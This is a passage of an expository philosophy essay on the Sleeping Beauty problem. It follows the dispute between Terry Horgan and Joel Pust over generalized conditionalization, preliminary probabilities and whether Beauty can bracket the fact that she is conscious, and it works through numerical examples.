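# Joel Pust's objection to Horgan and Mahtani's generalized conditionalization

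## The Sleeping Beauty problem and the first dispute between Horgan and Pust

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a puzzle in the philosophy of probability about how confident someone should be that a coin landed heads when she has lost track of the day. Most philosophers who write about it answer either 1/3 or 1/2. Terry Horgan and Anna Mahtani (2013) argued for 1/3 in *Generalized conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty problem*. They used a rule they call generalized conditionalization, which lets a thinker set aside something she already knows, assign probabilities without it, and then take it back into account.

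Joel Pust, a philosopher at the University of Delaware, had objected to Horgan's use of this device since 2008. He argued that Beauty cannot set aside the fact that she is awake, because anyone in a position to assign probabilities already knows that they are awake. If he is right, Horgan has not explained why waking up is evidence against heads, and anyone who thinks the probability of heads is 1/3 needs a different argument for it. Pust replied to the joint paper in 2014, and Horgan (2015) answered alone in *Generalized Conditionalization and the Sleeping Beauty Problem, II*. Both papers are hard to follow without knowledge of the earlier dispute.

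### The puzzle and its two answers

On Sunday, experimenters explain their plan to Beauty, who is perfectly rational, and put her into a dreamless sleep. They toss a fair coin. On Monday they wake her briefly and then put her back to sleep. If the coin lands heads, she sleeps until Wednesday. If it lands tails, they erase her memory of the Monday awakening and wake her again on Tuesday, so that the two awakenings feel exactly the same to her. Beauty is now awake and remembers the plan, but she cannot tell whether it is Monday or Tuesday. What should her credence in heads be, meaning her degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that the coin landed heads?

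Adam Elga published the problem in 2000 and answered 1/3. In 2001, David Lewis answered 1/2. Philosophers call the two camps thirders and halfers.

Halfers argue that Beauty's credence in heads should still be 1/2 when she wakes. It was 1/2 on Sunday because the coin is fair, and she already knew then that she would wake at least once however the coin landed. So when she wakes, she seems to learn nothing that bears on the coin. Thirders can point out that if the experiment were run a hundred times, there would be about fifty awakenings after heads and about a hundred after tails. About a third of all awakenings would therefore follow heads, and Beauty can't tell which awakening she is in.

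Halfers also disagree with each other about what Beauty's credence in heads should be if someone then tells her that it is Monday. Lewis held that it should rise to 2/3, while double halfers hold that it should stay at 1/2.

The dispute involves four possibilities: H1 (heads and today is Monday), H2 (heads and today is Tuesday), T1 (tails and today is Monday), and T2 (tails and today is Tuesday). When Beauty is awake, she knows that H2 is false, because after heads the experimenters leave her asleep on Tuesday. Horgan and Pust disagree about what probability H2 has before she takes that into account.

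### Conditionalization and the word "today"

The standard rule for changing one's credences is conditionalization. On learning E, and nothing more, one's new credence in a statement A should equal one's old credence in A given E:

P_new(A) = P_old(A | E) = P_old(A & E) / P_old(E), provided that P_old(E) is greater than 0.

Suppose someone rolls a die out of sight and reports that the result is even. The old credence in a six, 1/6, is divided by the old credence in an even number, 1/2, to give a new credence in a six of 1/3. *Conditionalization*, a chapter written for *The Blackwell Companion to Epistemology*, traces the rule to the idea that what we believe after learning something should match what we believed when we only supposed it.

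Self-locating statements, which are about who, where or when one is, create a problem for the rule. In a well-known example, the philosopher John Perry imagines following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, then realising that the sack is in his own cart. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but "I am making a mess" was a new belief.

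Conditionalization can handle a discovery like Perry's, but it handles the passing of time badly, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) explains. At 11:30 a professor is certain that it is not yet noon. Half an hour later she ought to be certain that it is. But conditionalization can never lower a credence of 1 or raise a credence of 0. The rule works for statements such as "the atomic number of lead is 82", which do not become true or false while one is investigating them. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers now broadly agree that the rule needs some amendment or supplement for self-locating beliefs, but they disagree about which one.

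Beauty has the same problem as the professor. On Sunday she is certain that today is Sunday, so her credence in "today is Monday" is 0, and the formula would require dividing by zero. She must either ignore self-locating statements when she updates, which favors the halfer's view, or find another way to include them.

### Horgan's argument

Horgan brought them in by doing the updating at a single moment. He first published the argument in 2004 and restated it compactly in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the generalized Sleeping Beauty problem* (Horgan 2007). On waking, Beauty acquires information that she did not have on Sunday, which she could express as "the experimenters woke me today". Horgan counts this information as relevant because it rules out H2, which was compatible with everything she knew on Sunday.

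To measure its effect, Beauty first works with only part of what she now knows. She keeps the details of the plan and the fact that today is Monday or Tuesday. She brackets, or sets aside, the fact that the experimenters woke her today. Relative to this reduced information she gives each of the four possibilities a preliminary probability of 1/4. Then she puts the bracketed fact back and conditionalizes on it. That rules out H2, and the other three keep their proportions:

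P(heads | they woke me today) = P(H1) / [P(H1) + P(T1) + P(T2)] = (1/4) / (3/4) = 1/3.

| Possibility | Preliminary probability | Probability once she counts the waking |
|---|---|---|
| H1 (heads, Monday) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| H2 (heads, Tuesday) | 1/4 | 0 |
| T1 (tails, Monday) | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| T2 (tails, Tuesday) | 1/4 | 1/3 |

The 2007 paper simply assigns the four equal values. These are natural enough, because the coin is fair and nothing in the reduced information favours one day over the other or connects the day with the coin.

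Horgan calls this updating synchronic because it all happens at one time, whereas ordinary updating is diachronic because it starts from credences the person held earlier. Beauty held no earlier credences of the right kind, since on Sunday she knew what day it was and the four possibilities about "today" were not open to her. Horgan considers this only a small departure from ordinary updating. He points out that even in an ordinary case, one starts from probabilities relative to part of what one now knows, and that part happens to be everything relevant that one knew before.

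Elga, also a thirder, had held that Beauty's credence changes even though she learns nothing relevant. Horgan thought this left thirders exposed to a challenge from Roger White, who generalized the problem in 2006. In White's version, a device goes off each time the experimenters would have woken Beauty, and it has a chance c of waking her. If c is less than 1, she may sleep through the whole experiment, so when she wakes she learns that she wakes at least once. The probability of this is c if the coin landed heads and 2c − c² if it landed tails. If she conditionalizes her Sunday credences on it, her credence in heads becomes 1/(3 − c), which is 1/2 when c is 1, 0.4 when c is 1/2, and close to 1/3 when c is tiny. White argued that any sensible answer must vary with c in a similar way, and that thirders' answers do not.

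Horgan replied that White had Beauty conditionalize on too little. "They woke me today" entails "they wake me at least once" and is more informative. If she conditionalizes on the stronger statement, H1, T1 and T2 each contribute c/4 to a total of 3c/4, so heads has a probability of 1/3 whatever c is. This seems to me a good reply if Beauty is entitled to treat "they woke me today" as having had a probability below 1 until she took account of it, an assumption on which Horgan's whole argument depends.

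In a 2008 blog post, *Terry Horgan on Sleeping Beauty*, the halfer Wolfgang Schwarz found a different fault with the preliminary probabilities. He argued that they leave out Beauty's memory of what she believed on Sunday, and that a rational person should normally trust her earlier self. On Sunday she was sure that the next thing she would learn was exactly what she has now learned, and taking that into account, her credence in heads was 1/2. Schwarz conceded that 1/3 may be right in some versions of the story if the question is only what Beauty's present evidence supports, not how she should revise her earlier beliefs. Pust's objection is harder for the thirder to avoid, because he attacks the preliminary probabilities without appealing to Sunday.

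### Pust's objection

Pust (2008), in *Horgan on sleeping beauty*, credited Horgan with the clearest account of why Beauty has evidence against heads, but argued that Horgan neglected what an epistemic probability is. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, reproduces the argument in full. A paraphrase follows.

1. An epistemic probability is how strongly someone in a logically possible epistemic situation ought to believe a statement.
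2. Anyone in any such situation ought to be completely certain of "I am conscious now".
3. So Beauty's preliminary probability for "I am conscious now" is 1.
4. Her preliminary probability for "I am conscious now only if the experimenters woke me today" is also 1.
5. So her preliminary probability for "the experimenters woke me today" is 1.
6. Given that they woke her today, the probability of H2 is 0.
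7. So her preliminary probability for H2 is 0.

Pust's reasoning is valid. If a statement has probability 1, anything with probability 1 given that statement also has probability 1, and anything with probability 0 given it has probability 0. Pust therefore assigns the disputed possibility a probability of 0, but Horgan's argument requires 1/4.

Horgan partly anticipated the difficulty in a footnote to the 2007 paper, where he says that Beauty must also bracket the information that she is awake right now, since if it were Tuesday after heads she would be in dreamless sleep. Pust denies that she can do this. In his view, she can imagine not knowing the day or the result of the toss, and a person could lack that knowledge, but no one could weigh probabilities without knowing that she is conscious.

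Pust had defended this principle before applying it to Sleeping Beauty. In *Cartesian Knowledge and Confirmation* (2007), he argued that one's own existence as a conscious creature belongs to the background of every epistemic probability, and so can never be evidence for anything. His targets included some versions of the fine-tuning argument, which takes the fact that the universe permits life as evidence for God or for many universes. A thirder who rejects the principle therefore takes a side in other disputes too.

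The claim that Beauty is conscious only if the experimenters woke her depends on her sleep being dreamless, and Ackermans gets around it by giving her a lucid dream each morning before anyone wakes her. The claim that everyone must be certain of being conscious holds more generally, but one could dispute it too. A woman in dreamless sleep still knows her own name, so perhaps she is in some sort of epistemic situation, though it is harder to say what she *ought* to believe then.

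Even if the objection succeeds, it does not follow that the answer is 1/2. H1, T1 and T2 then share all of the preliminary probability, and conditionalizing on "they woke me today" changes nothing, because that statement already has probability 1. A thirder can still assign 1/3 to each, and a halfer can still assign 1/2 to heads and divide the rest between T1 and T2. But the thirder can no longer argue for 1/3 by starting with four probabilities of 1/4 and conditionalizing to get three of 1/3.

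### Support without a believer

Horgan (2008), in *Synchronic Bayesian updating and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, rejected Pust's starting definition. He did not dispute that Beauty could never be in an epistemic situation in which H2 is true, but called this irrelevant. He took 1/4 to be H2's degree of evidential support, meaning how strongly the reduced information favours it. Pust had treated it as a rational credence, the degree to which some possible person should believe H2. If Horgan is right to separate the two, "I am conscious now" can have a probability below 1 relative to some body of information even though everyone who considers it should be certain of it.

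Horgan's distinction has some appeal apart from the Sleeping Beauty problem. Suppose that a fair coin, tossed long ago, settled whether any thinking creature would ever exist. Relative to that statement alone, "no thinking creature ever exists" seems to have support 1/2. Nobody could be in a situation in which it is true, yet it sounds odd to say that the information about the coin supports it to degree 0. Pust argued against this kind of judgment in 2007, so the example is unlikely to persuade him.

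The question is what such a number has to do with Beauty. She wants to know what to believe, and Horgan's calculation ends in a credence. So at some point degrees of support have to constrain credences, and this is where Pust pressed in his second reply, *Sleeping Beauty, Evidential Support and Indexical Knowledge* (2013). He argued that Horgan's reasoning cannot survive once one combines the most plausible account of degrees of support with any of the three main accounts of indexical thought, at least if the combination is to put plausible limits on what a rational person believes. (Indexical thoughts are those we express with words such as "I", "now" and "today".)

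The accounts differ over what someone believes when she believes that today is Tuesday. Ackermans, discussing another of Pust's papers, describes one on which she believes a special proposition that she can grasp only at that time, so "it is raining now" expresses one proposition at 12:00 and another at 12:05. David Lewis held that she ascribes to herself the property of being located on a Tuesday. Perry held that she believes an ordinary proposition while in a particular kind of belief state, and that this state accounts for the "today".

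The difficulty is perhaps easiest to see on Lewis's account, where believing H2 means ascribing to oneself the property of being at a Tuesday after heads. Beauty has that property while she is asleep on such a Tuesday, but she is not ascribing anything to herself. If degrees of support are a guide for those who ascribe properties to themselves, it seems they should take only conscious thinkers into account. No conscious thinker in the experiment has this property, so H2 would get 0. If they also take sleepers into account, H2 can get the 1/4 Horgan wants, but he needs to explain why a number that depends on sleepers should guide the beliefs of someone who knows she is awake. I think his best answer is that it guides them only at the end, after she has added back the fact that she is awake, when H2 has dropped to 0 anyway. The final 1/3 would still depend on proportions that were never anyone's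 rational credences.

Pust's general reason for distrusting such proportions is clearer in a later paper that does not discuss Horgan, *A Conflict Between Indexical Credal Transparency & Relevance Confirmation* (2021). There he considered the view that a degree of support is, first, an objective relation between evidence and hypothesis and, second, the credence that is rational for anyone who has that evidence as her total evidence. The second part does not apply if no rational person could have a certain body of information as her total evidence. Asking how confident a rational person would be if she had only that information is then asking about an impossible case, and on the standard theory of such conditionals any answer is trivially true.

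But requiring every body of information to be one that some rational person could have as the whole of her knowledge causes trouble in ordinary cases too. In the same paper Pust argues that an ideally rational person is always certain of her own current credences. When she is unsure whether the die landed on an even number, she is certain that she is unsure, and when she learns that it did, she loses that certainty and gains a different one. So what she knew before is never simply part of what she knows after, and the familiar idea that E is evidence for H when adding E to what one knows makes H more probable never applies. Pust is inclined to accept this and give up the familiar idea. A thirder may prefer to conclude that something is wrong with the requirement, since it would undermine reasoning about the die as much as Beauty's reasoning about Tuesday.

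Horgan did not concede either, and he responded again in "The Exchange Continued", a chapter of his 2017 collection *Essays on Paradoxes*, which also has a new essay on epistemic probability. He takes the Sleeping Beauty problem to show something general about probability, namely that some questions call for preliminary probabilities that are not prior probabilities, and that these can attach to possibilities about where one is in time. He draws a related lesson from the two-envelope paradox, a puzzle about whether to swap one sealed envelope of money for another: a statement can have an epistemic probability above zero even when it could not possibly have been true. H2 is a milder case, because there can be a Tuesday after heads with Beauty asleep, though she cannot be awake and thinking about it at the time.

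## The argument from generalized conditionalization

In 2013 Horgan and Mahtani offered a new argument for 1/3 and rested it on a general principle about updating, which they defended separately. If the principle is sound, Beauty is doing what people do in quite ordinary cases. It goes beyond ordinary conditionalization in two ways, which Horgan summarized two years later. A thinker may bracket evidence she already has and then conditionalize on it, and she may assign probabilities to possibilities about the present time that were not open to her before. (Michael Titelbaum gives the same name to a different rule, for people who lose memories, in the chapter *Generalized Conditionalization* (2012).)

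### Bracketing old evidence

If someone's credence in E is 1, then her credence in A given E equals her credence in A, and conditionalizing on E changes nothing. Yet E may be a large part of her reason for believing A. Philosophers of science call this the problem of old evidence. In 1915, Einstein showed that general relativity explains why Mercury's orbit departs slightly from Newton's predictions, which astronomers had known for half a century. The orbit seems to be good evidence for the theory, even though Einstein already knew about it.

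Bracketing is one way round the problem. Suppose that Ravi buys a kettle and it leaks. When he complains, the shop tells him that it gets 80% of its kettles from a northern factory, where 5% of them leak, and 20% from a southern factory, where 30% leak. How likely is it that his kettle came from the south? Ravi sets the leak aside for a moment, which leaves a preliminary probability of 0.2. Then he puts the leak back:

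P(south | it leaks) = (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 0.6.

Ravi never had a credence of 0.2 that his kettle came from the south. He had not heard of either factory before he complained, and by the time he heard of them, he knew about the leak. The 0.2 is a probability relative to part of what he knows now, which is why Horgan speaks of preliminary probabilities rather than priors. In *Bayesian Beauty*, Milano identifies the reliance on preliminary probabilities as the difference between Horgan's rule and the standard one. These probabilities also fit Horgan's general outlook, since he uses Bayesian updating but describes himself as "no fan of Bayesianism". By "Bayesianism" he means a package of views that includes a subjectivist account of what probabilities are.

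When Ravi sets aside the leak, he must also set aside the puddle on his kitchen counter, or 0.2 will be the wrong credence to start from. For the same reason, Beauty has to bracket the fact that she is awake along with the fact that the experimenters woke her. A shop assistant who had not seen the kettle could know exactly what Ravi knows apart from the leak, and could have a credence of 0.2. Beauty's case is harder, because it is much less clear that anyone could know what she knows apart from being awake. The kettle example therefore supports bracketing in general, but it doesn't settle whether Beauty can do it.

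Horgan and Mahtani call the kind of updating they need "synchronic conditionalization on old information". The information is old because the thinker already has it when she begins to calculate. Horgan's earlier paper treated Beauty's waking as new information, and it is new compared with what she knew on Sunday, but it can still be old in this sense because she learns it before she calculates.

### Possibilities about today

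The other extension concerns what the probabilities are about. Ravi could have asked about the factories before he bought the kettle, and an ordinary update would then have given him the same 0.6. Beauty could not have done the same, because on Sunday she knew what day it was.

She also cannot get the four possibilities H1, H2, T1 and T2 just by subdividing the ones she considered on Sunday. From a perspective outside time, H1 and H2 are compatible, because if the coin lands heads, both Monday and Tuesday will come. As Milano notes, they exclude each other only for someone who is located on one of the days and asks which day it is.

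So the central step of the argument is not an update from Sunday's credences, although Beauty does use what she learned on Sunday about the experiment's plan and the coin's fairness. That information is why she assigns heads 1/2 before taking her waking into account.

### The procedure

Beauty can apply the rule using the same steps and numbers as Horgan's 2007 argument. She sets aside the information that she is awake, assigns H1, H2, T1 and T2 a probability of 1/4 each, and then conditionalizes on being awake to reach 1/3 for heads.

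A halfer should object to assigning probability 1/4 to each of the four possibilities. The coin's fairness only justifies giving heads and tails 1/2 each. To get quarters, Beauty must also divide each half evenly between the two days.

Exactly which days she starts with matters less, because the result depends only on the proportions between H1, T1 and T2, the possibilities that survive her awakening. In the version Schwarz heard Horgan present in 2008, Beauty begins without knowing how much time has passed, so it might also be Wednesday or later. Her awakening also rules out these extra days, and if all the days had equal weight, the answer is still 1/3. Schwarz complained that such a Beauty has forgotten everything she ever learned and must work out the plan again from her memories, though he thought Horgan probably meant her to carry it over from Sunday.

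### How much depends on H2

A short calculation, which is not part of Horgan and Mahtani's argument, brings out what the two sides disagree about. Let heads have a preliminary probability of 1/2 in all, and let h be the part of it that belongs to H2. Then H1 has 1/2 − h. Conditionalizing on the waking removes H2, which leaves a total of 1 − h, so

P(heads | they woke me today) = (1/2 − h) / (1 − h).

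The last column of the table gives Beauty's credence in heads if she then learns it is Monday, assuming T1 and T2 each started at 1/4.

| Preliminary probability of H2 (h) | Heads on waking | Heads on learning that it is Monday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 1/8 | 3/7 | 3/5 |
| 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 3/8 | 1/5 | 1/3 |

H2's final probability is 0 in every row. Its preliminary probability matters because H1 and H2 split the 1/2 assigned to heads, so a higher probability for H2 means a lower one for H1. When the waking eliminates H2, heads loses H2's share and tails loses nothing.

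Milano reaches an equivalent formula, α/(1 + α), where α is the probability that today is Monday given heads, so α = 1 − 2h. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, derives another equivalent formula for a Beauty who has lucid dreams before anyone wakes her. Milano concludes that Lewis and the thirders can both conditionalize in the standard way and differ only in their starting probabilities.

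To give H2 a positive probability and still end at 1/2, the halfer must start with heads more likely than tails. When h is 1/5, for example, heads needs a preliminary probability of 3/5, which is hard to defend for a fair coin. Her only other options are to set h at 0 or to deny that Beauty should conditionalize on the waking at all.

The Monday column gives some support to the thirder. Horgan, like most writers on the problem, thinks it makes no difference whether the experimenters toss the coin before or after the Monday awakening. If they toss it afterwards, then on the first row Beauty is 2/3 confident that a fair coin not yet tossed will land heads. Only h = 1/4 gives 1/2 in this column. A double halfer could get 1/2 in both columns by giving T2 a probability of 0 as well, but then, as Milano points out, the model no longer represents Beauty's uncertainty about the day.

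However, a thirder can make this argument without mentioning H2. If Beauty should have credence 1/2 in heads on learning that it is Monday, then H1 and T1 are equally likely when she wakes. If she also has no reason to favor one day over the other given tails, T1 and T2 are equally likely too, so all three have probability 1/3. Elga gave this argument in 2000. It is a reason to accept Horgan and Mahtani's answer, but it does not show that conditionalizing on the waking explains why that answer is right.

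### Whether H2 can start with a quarter

Milano defends h = 1/4 directly. The experiment lasts two days however the coin lands, so Beauty should treat today as if some random process had picked it from the two. This argument relies on the principle that one should give equal probabilities to possibilities one has no reason to distinguish, which Milano admits is controversial. But a halfer can accept the principle and still object that the random process should pick only from days on which Beauty is awake to ask the question.

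In reply, Milano points out that we often give positive probabilities to things we could never learn. Someone who buys travel insurance thinks it possible that her plane will crash and kill her, although she could never find out that it had. This shows that Beauty's inability to learn H2 is not enough to give H2 a probability of 0. But the traveler is thinking about the future, and she can rationally believe today that she will die tomorrow. H2 is about the present, so it is closer to "I am dead now", and it is much less obvious that she should give that a positive probability.

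Milano also argues that setting h at 0 contradicts the plan. If H2 has probability 0, then Beauty is certain to be awake, supposing that today is Tuesday, but under the plan she has only an even chance of being awake on Tuesday. A halfer can accept both statements. The chance that the experimenters wake Beauty on Tuesday is 1/2, because they wake her then only if the coin lands tails. The probability that *I am awake now*, supposing that today is Tuesday, may still be 1 if anyone who supposes this must be awake. On this view, the plan determines the probability of heads but not how to divide it between H1 and H2.

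### The attacks of 2008

Horgan and Mahtani maintain that their argument is immune to two objections that Pust made in 2008 to other arguments for 1/3. Beauty's credence in H2 is 0 on Sunday, because she is certain that it is Sunday, and 0 after she wakes, because she is certain that she is awake. If she had to start from either of these credences, she could never reach a credence of 1/4 in H2. Generalized conditionalization might help because it lets her start from neither.

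Even if Beauty may bracket the fact that she is awake, that permission does not determine what probabilities remain when she does. Pust argued that "I am conscious now" keeps a probability of 1 whatever else she sets aside. The thirder still has to answer him, for example with Horgan's earlier reply about evidential support.

A thirder could instead have Beauty bracket the schedule of awakenings, which she has known since Sunday. She would remain certain throughout that she is awake. She would also know that someone tossed a fair coin and that today is Monday or Tuesday, but would set aside how the result affects when the experimenters wake her. Being awake would then no longer rule out a Tuesday after heads. A volunteer who never heard the schedule could actually be in this position, so H2 can have a positive probability even by Pust's standard.

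This version has its own difficulty, because learning the schedule on Sunday told Beauty nothing about the coin, and it is unclear why putting it back should tell her something now. Suppose that, with the schedule bracketed, she thinks the experimenters are equally likely to skip Tuesday after heads or after tails. Since she is awake, there are six possibilities: H1, T1 and T2 if they skip it after heads, and H1, H2 and T1 if they skip it after tails. If each has probability 1/6, putting back the real schedule leaves the first three equally probable, so heads has probability 1/3.

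She could also start by giving each combination of schedule and result a probability of 1/4, divided equally among the days she would be awake. Under the real schedule, H1 then has 1/4 and T1 and T2 have 1/8 each, so heads has probability 1/2 given that schedule. The formula above does not apply here, because the schedule rules out more than H2. Both starting points treat the coin as fair and give H2 a positive probability, which is 1/6 if the six possibilities have equal weight and 1/8 if the combinations do. So a thirder who takes this route no longer has to bracket being awake, but needs a reason to give the six possibilities equal weight.

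## Pust's objections and Horgan's reply

Horgan and Mahtani had said that their argument was immune to two of Pust's earlier attacks. Pust replied in *Beauty and Generalized Conditionalization* (2014), and Horgan answered in 2015. Horgan maintains that Pust's objections do not undermine the argument, but admits that they show a need for several elaborations, which he considers "independently plausible". Horgan's summary of his answer does not list the objections, so this account relies on what the two philosophers wrote elsewhere and on the works Horgan cited in 2015.

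Pust does not seem to have replied to Horgan again. His own list of publications, which runs to 2024, includes a defense of double halfers against Michael Titelbaum but no later reply.

### Whether H2 can have a positive probability

In the argument, Beauty sets aside the fact that she is awake and then gives H2 a preliminary probability of 1/4. Pust objected to an earlier version of this step in 2008, arguing that anyone who assigns probabilities must be certain of being conscious. He probably renewed the objection in 2014. Ackermans groups the 2014 reply with Pust's 2008 and 2013 papers as objections to synchronic updating, and Horgan cites both earlier papers in his answer.

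Part of the difficulty comes from the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio. Let P be Beauty's credences after she wakes, and let K be the reduced information, which leaves out her being awake. She still knows K, so P(K) = 1. Her credence in H2 is 0. Therefore

P(H2 | K) = P(H2 & K) / P(K) = 0 / 1 = 0.

So the 1/4 cannot be a conditional credence that Beauty now has. Horgan needs a separate function, S(A, K), for degrees of evidential support, and he cannot derive it from her present credences. With such a function he can hold that S(H2, K) = 1/4.

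Some reasons to want a function like this have nothing to do with Sleeping Beauty. Alan Hájek's *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, one of the few works that Horgan cites in 2015, argues that the ratio does not define conditional probability. Suppose someone picks a point on the Earth's surface at random. The probability that it lies exactly on the equator is 0, so the ratio would require dividing by zero. But if it is on the equator, the probability that it is in the western hemisphere is surely 1/2. Horgan's citation suggests that one of his elaborations was to treat conditional probability as basic.

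The philosopher Nevin Climenhaga gives Horgan another kind of support. He rejects the assumption that formal epistemology is mainly about credences, which he finds among both subjective and objective Bayesians. If he is right, Pust should not have begun by defining an epistemic probability as how strongly someone ought to believe a statement.

However, Pust could accept the function S but reject Horgan's number by saying that S("I am conscious now", K) = 1 whatever K is. H2 would then get 0, as before. Horgan therefore needs a reason to think that some information leaves it open whether one is conscious.

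David Kaplan's work on words such as "I" and "now" may provide one. Kaplan distinguished what is true of a person at a time from what that person could truly say then. Nobody can truly say "I am not speaking now", yet it is true of most people most of the time. Similarly, "I am asleep, and it is a Tuesday after heads" can be true of Beauty although she can never truly think it. K leaves H2 open if support depends on what could be true of her, but rules it out if support depends on what she could truly think. Kaplan's distinction shows that the first option makes sense, but not that Beauty should rely on it in deciding what to believe.

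### Horgan's later account of epistemic probability

In "Epistemic Probability", a chapter of *Essays on Paradoxes* (2017), Horgan defended several unusual claims about epistemic probability that he had come to accept while working on paradoxes. He had concluded from the two-envelope paradox that epistemic probability is "weakly hyper-intensional", which means, roughly, that two statements can differ in probability even though they could not possibly differ in truth. His 2015 reply probably drew on this idea too, since it cites the article in which he first worked on the idea.

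The idea is plausible in ordinary cases. The evening star and the morning star are both Venus, and on the usual view they could not have been two different planets. An early astronomer who didn't know this could still reasonably assign a probability of 1/2 to their being different. Philosophers therefore have good reason to allow for such cases, independent of the Sleeping Beauty problem.

But Pust can allow for them too, because the astronomer is a conscious person who could have that credence. Beauty has difficulty with H2 because she cannot be awake when it is true.

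Hyper-intensionality does not block Pust's derivation either. He does not assume that "I am conscious now" and "the experimenters woke me today" must have the same probability because they mean the same thing. To reject the derivation, Horgan has to deny that Beauty must be certain that she is conscious, or deny that she must be certain that she is conscious only if the experimenters woke her. The Venus example gives him no reason to deny either claim.

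### An observer who could have the credence

A thirder might do better to find a conscious person who can give H2 a probability of 1/4. Suppose a laboratory assistant knows the plan but has lost track of the day and has not yet looked in on Beauty. He can give 1/4 to each combination of coin result and day. This is consistent with Pust's principle, because the assistant is awake on Tuesday however the coin lands. If he then finds Beauty awake, he can rule out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and ordinary conditionalization lowers his credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3.

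For Beauty to borrow the assistant's reasoning, she would have to set aside who she is. She would remain certain that she is conscious but treat it as open whether she is Beauty or the assistant. Suppose she gives 1/4 to each combination of result and day, and then divides each quarter equally among the people who are awake that day. The assistant gets the whole quarter for a Tuesday after heads. Each of the other quarters gives Beauty 1/8. When she puts back the fact that she is Beauty,

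P(heads | I am Beauty) = (1/8) / (1/8 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 1/3.

Beauty has reached 1/3 without supposing that she might be unconscious. This answers Pust's 2008 objection better than appealing to a degree of support that no thinker could hold as a credence, although Horgan is not known to have given this answer.

It still depends on the order in which she divides the probabilities. After heads, there are three ways to be a conscious person in the laboratory: the assistant on Monday, the assistant on Tuesday, or Beauty on Monday. After tails there are four. If Beauty instead divides each result's 1/2 equally among these, each gets 1/6 after heads and 1/8 after tails. Putting back the fact that she is Beauty then gives

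P(heads | I am Beauty) = (1/6) / (1/6 + 1/8 + 1/8) = 2/5.

With no assistant this method gives 1/2, and with ten it gives 11/32, or about 0.34. It seems odd that Beauty's confidence about the coin should depend on the number of assistants. That is a reason to choose the day first and then the person, and it has some force against halfers. But this reason does not come from generalized conditionalization, since both methods bracket the same fact and conditionalize on it correctly.

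### What justifies the quarters

Even if Beauty may treat H2 as possible, she still needs a reason to give it a probability of 1/4. Pust's principle leads to a rival distribution, with 1/2 for H1, 0 for H2, and 1/4 each for T1 and T2, which leaves heads at 1/2. Both distributions treat the coin as fair and, given tails, the two days as equally likely. They differ because Horgan's treats the result and the day as independent, while the rival makes Monday certain given heads.

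In Horgan's original version, the best argument for giving each possibility a probability of one quarter is that the coin result and the day are independent once Beauty sets her waking aside, because nothing else connects them. But if she must remain certain that she is conscious, the information she has left still connects the result with the day, and the rival distribution is the natural one. So a thirder can use independence only against someone who already gives H2 a positive probability, and not to answer Pust's objection about consciousness.

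Elga argued in 2004 that one should give equal credence to positions within the same possible world if they are subjectively indistinguishable, meaning that one's experience is identical in both. In the original problem, this principle covers T1 and T2, since Beauty's awakenings feel the same, but not H1 and H2, because being awake on Monday is nothing like being in dreamless sleep on Tuesday. Ackermans can apply it to both pairs only because he gives Beauty the same lucid dream on both mornings. Horgan would therefore need a broader principle that treats days alike even when Beauty has no experience on one of them.

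Milano's point that the experiment lasts two days however the coin lands also helps less than it seems. Suppose that after heads the experimenters send Beauty home on Monday evening. The experiment then lasts one day after heads and two after tails. If she divides each result's 1/2 equally among the days of the experiment, H1 gets 1/2 and T1 and T2 get 1/4 each, so her probability for heads when she wakes is 1/2. Her answer should surely not depend on whether, after heads, she would spend Tuesday at the laboratory or at home. A thirder can avoid this by counting both calendar days in each case, but then needs to explain why calendar days are the right ones to count.

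Frequencies might seem a firmer basis for 1/3. In 2008 John Pollock and the members of his seminar, including Horgan, argued for that answer by direct inference, inferring the probability of a single case from a general statistic. They relied on Reichenbach's principle that one should use the statistic for the most specific category that applies. Half of all tosses in such experiments land heads, but only a third of awakenings follow heads, and information about an awakening seems more specific than information about a toss alone.

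In 2011, Pust objected that it is unclear in what sense the statistic for awakenings is more specific than the statistic for tosses, since an awakening is not a kind of toss and the statistic for awakenings concerns a toss together with a time. Horgan (2019) replied in *Direct Inference, Reichenbach's Principle, and the Sleeping Beauty Problem* by defining when one property is "logically stronger" than another even though they apply to different numbers of things. He also refined Reichenbach's principle to deal with another objection.

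Direct inference could supply the probabilities of 1/4 that Horgan needs in 2013 and 2015. If the experiment were run many times, about a quarter of all its Mondays and Tuesdays would be Tuesdays after heads. But a thirder who accepts direct inference can apply it to the awakenings and get 1/3 without H2 or generalized conditionalization.

A halfer will also doubt that the statistic for awakenings is the right one. Suppose a baker tosses a coin every morning and bakes one loaf after heads and two after tails. About a third of the loaves come from heads mornings, so if someone picks a loaf at random from a month's baking, the probability that it came from a heads morning is 1/3. If they instead pick a morning at random and then pick one of its loaves, the probability is 1/2. Thirders treat Beauty's awakening like a loaf picked from the month's baking, while halfers think the coin settles which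 morning it is before anyone picks a loaf. Horgan's definition may show that the argument follows Reichenbach's principle, but a halfer can take the baker example as a reason to doubt the principle in cases like this.

### Testing the rule's two departures

Pust's own views give him no general reason to reject either of the rule's two departures, bracketing and new possibilities about the present time, at least if one sets aside his later doubts about whether a rational person's evidence can ever simply grow.

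Many philosophers with no stake in the Sleeping Beauty problem find bracketing acceptable. On one common view, a person's credences at any time should equal some initial probabilities, conditional on everything she knows at that time. She need never have held those probabilities as credences. Pust's principle about consciousness would require them to make it certain that she is conscious, but they could still leave it open whether her kettle leaks.

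Pust also has little reason to object to possibilities about today merely because they are new. In 2012 he argued that people cannot have credences in such possibilities in advance, so he agrees with Horgan that Beauty cannot use her credences on Sunday to determine how likely it is that today is Monday. People who wake from a long nap often have to estimate the time without earlier credences of this kind.

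It can be harmless to set aside even the fact that one is awake. Suppose a church tosses a fair coin on Friday. It rings its bell at noon on Saturday however the coin lands, but at noon on Sunday only if the coin landed tails. Ravi plans to take one nap that weekend, and on Thursday he thinks he is equally likely to take it on Saturday or Sunday morning. He sleeps so deeply that only the bell would wake him before Monday. When the bell wakes him, he cannot remember which day it is.

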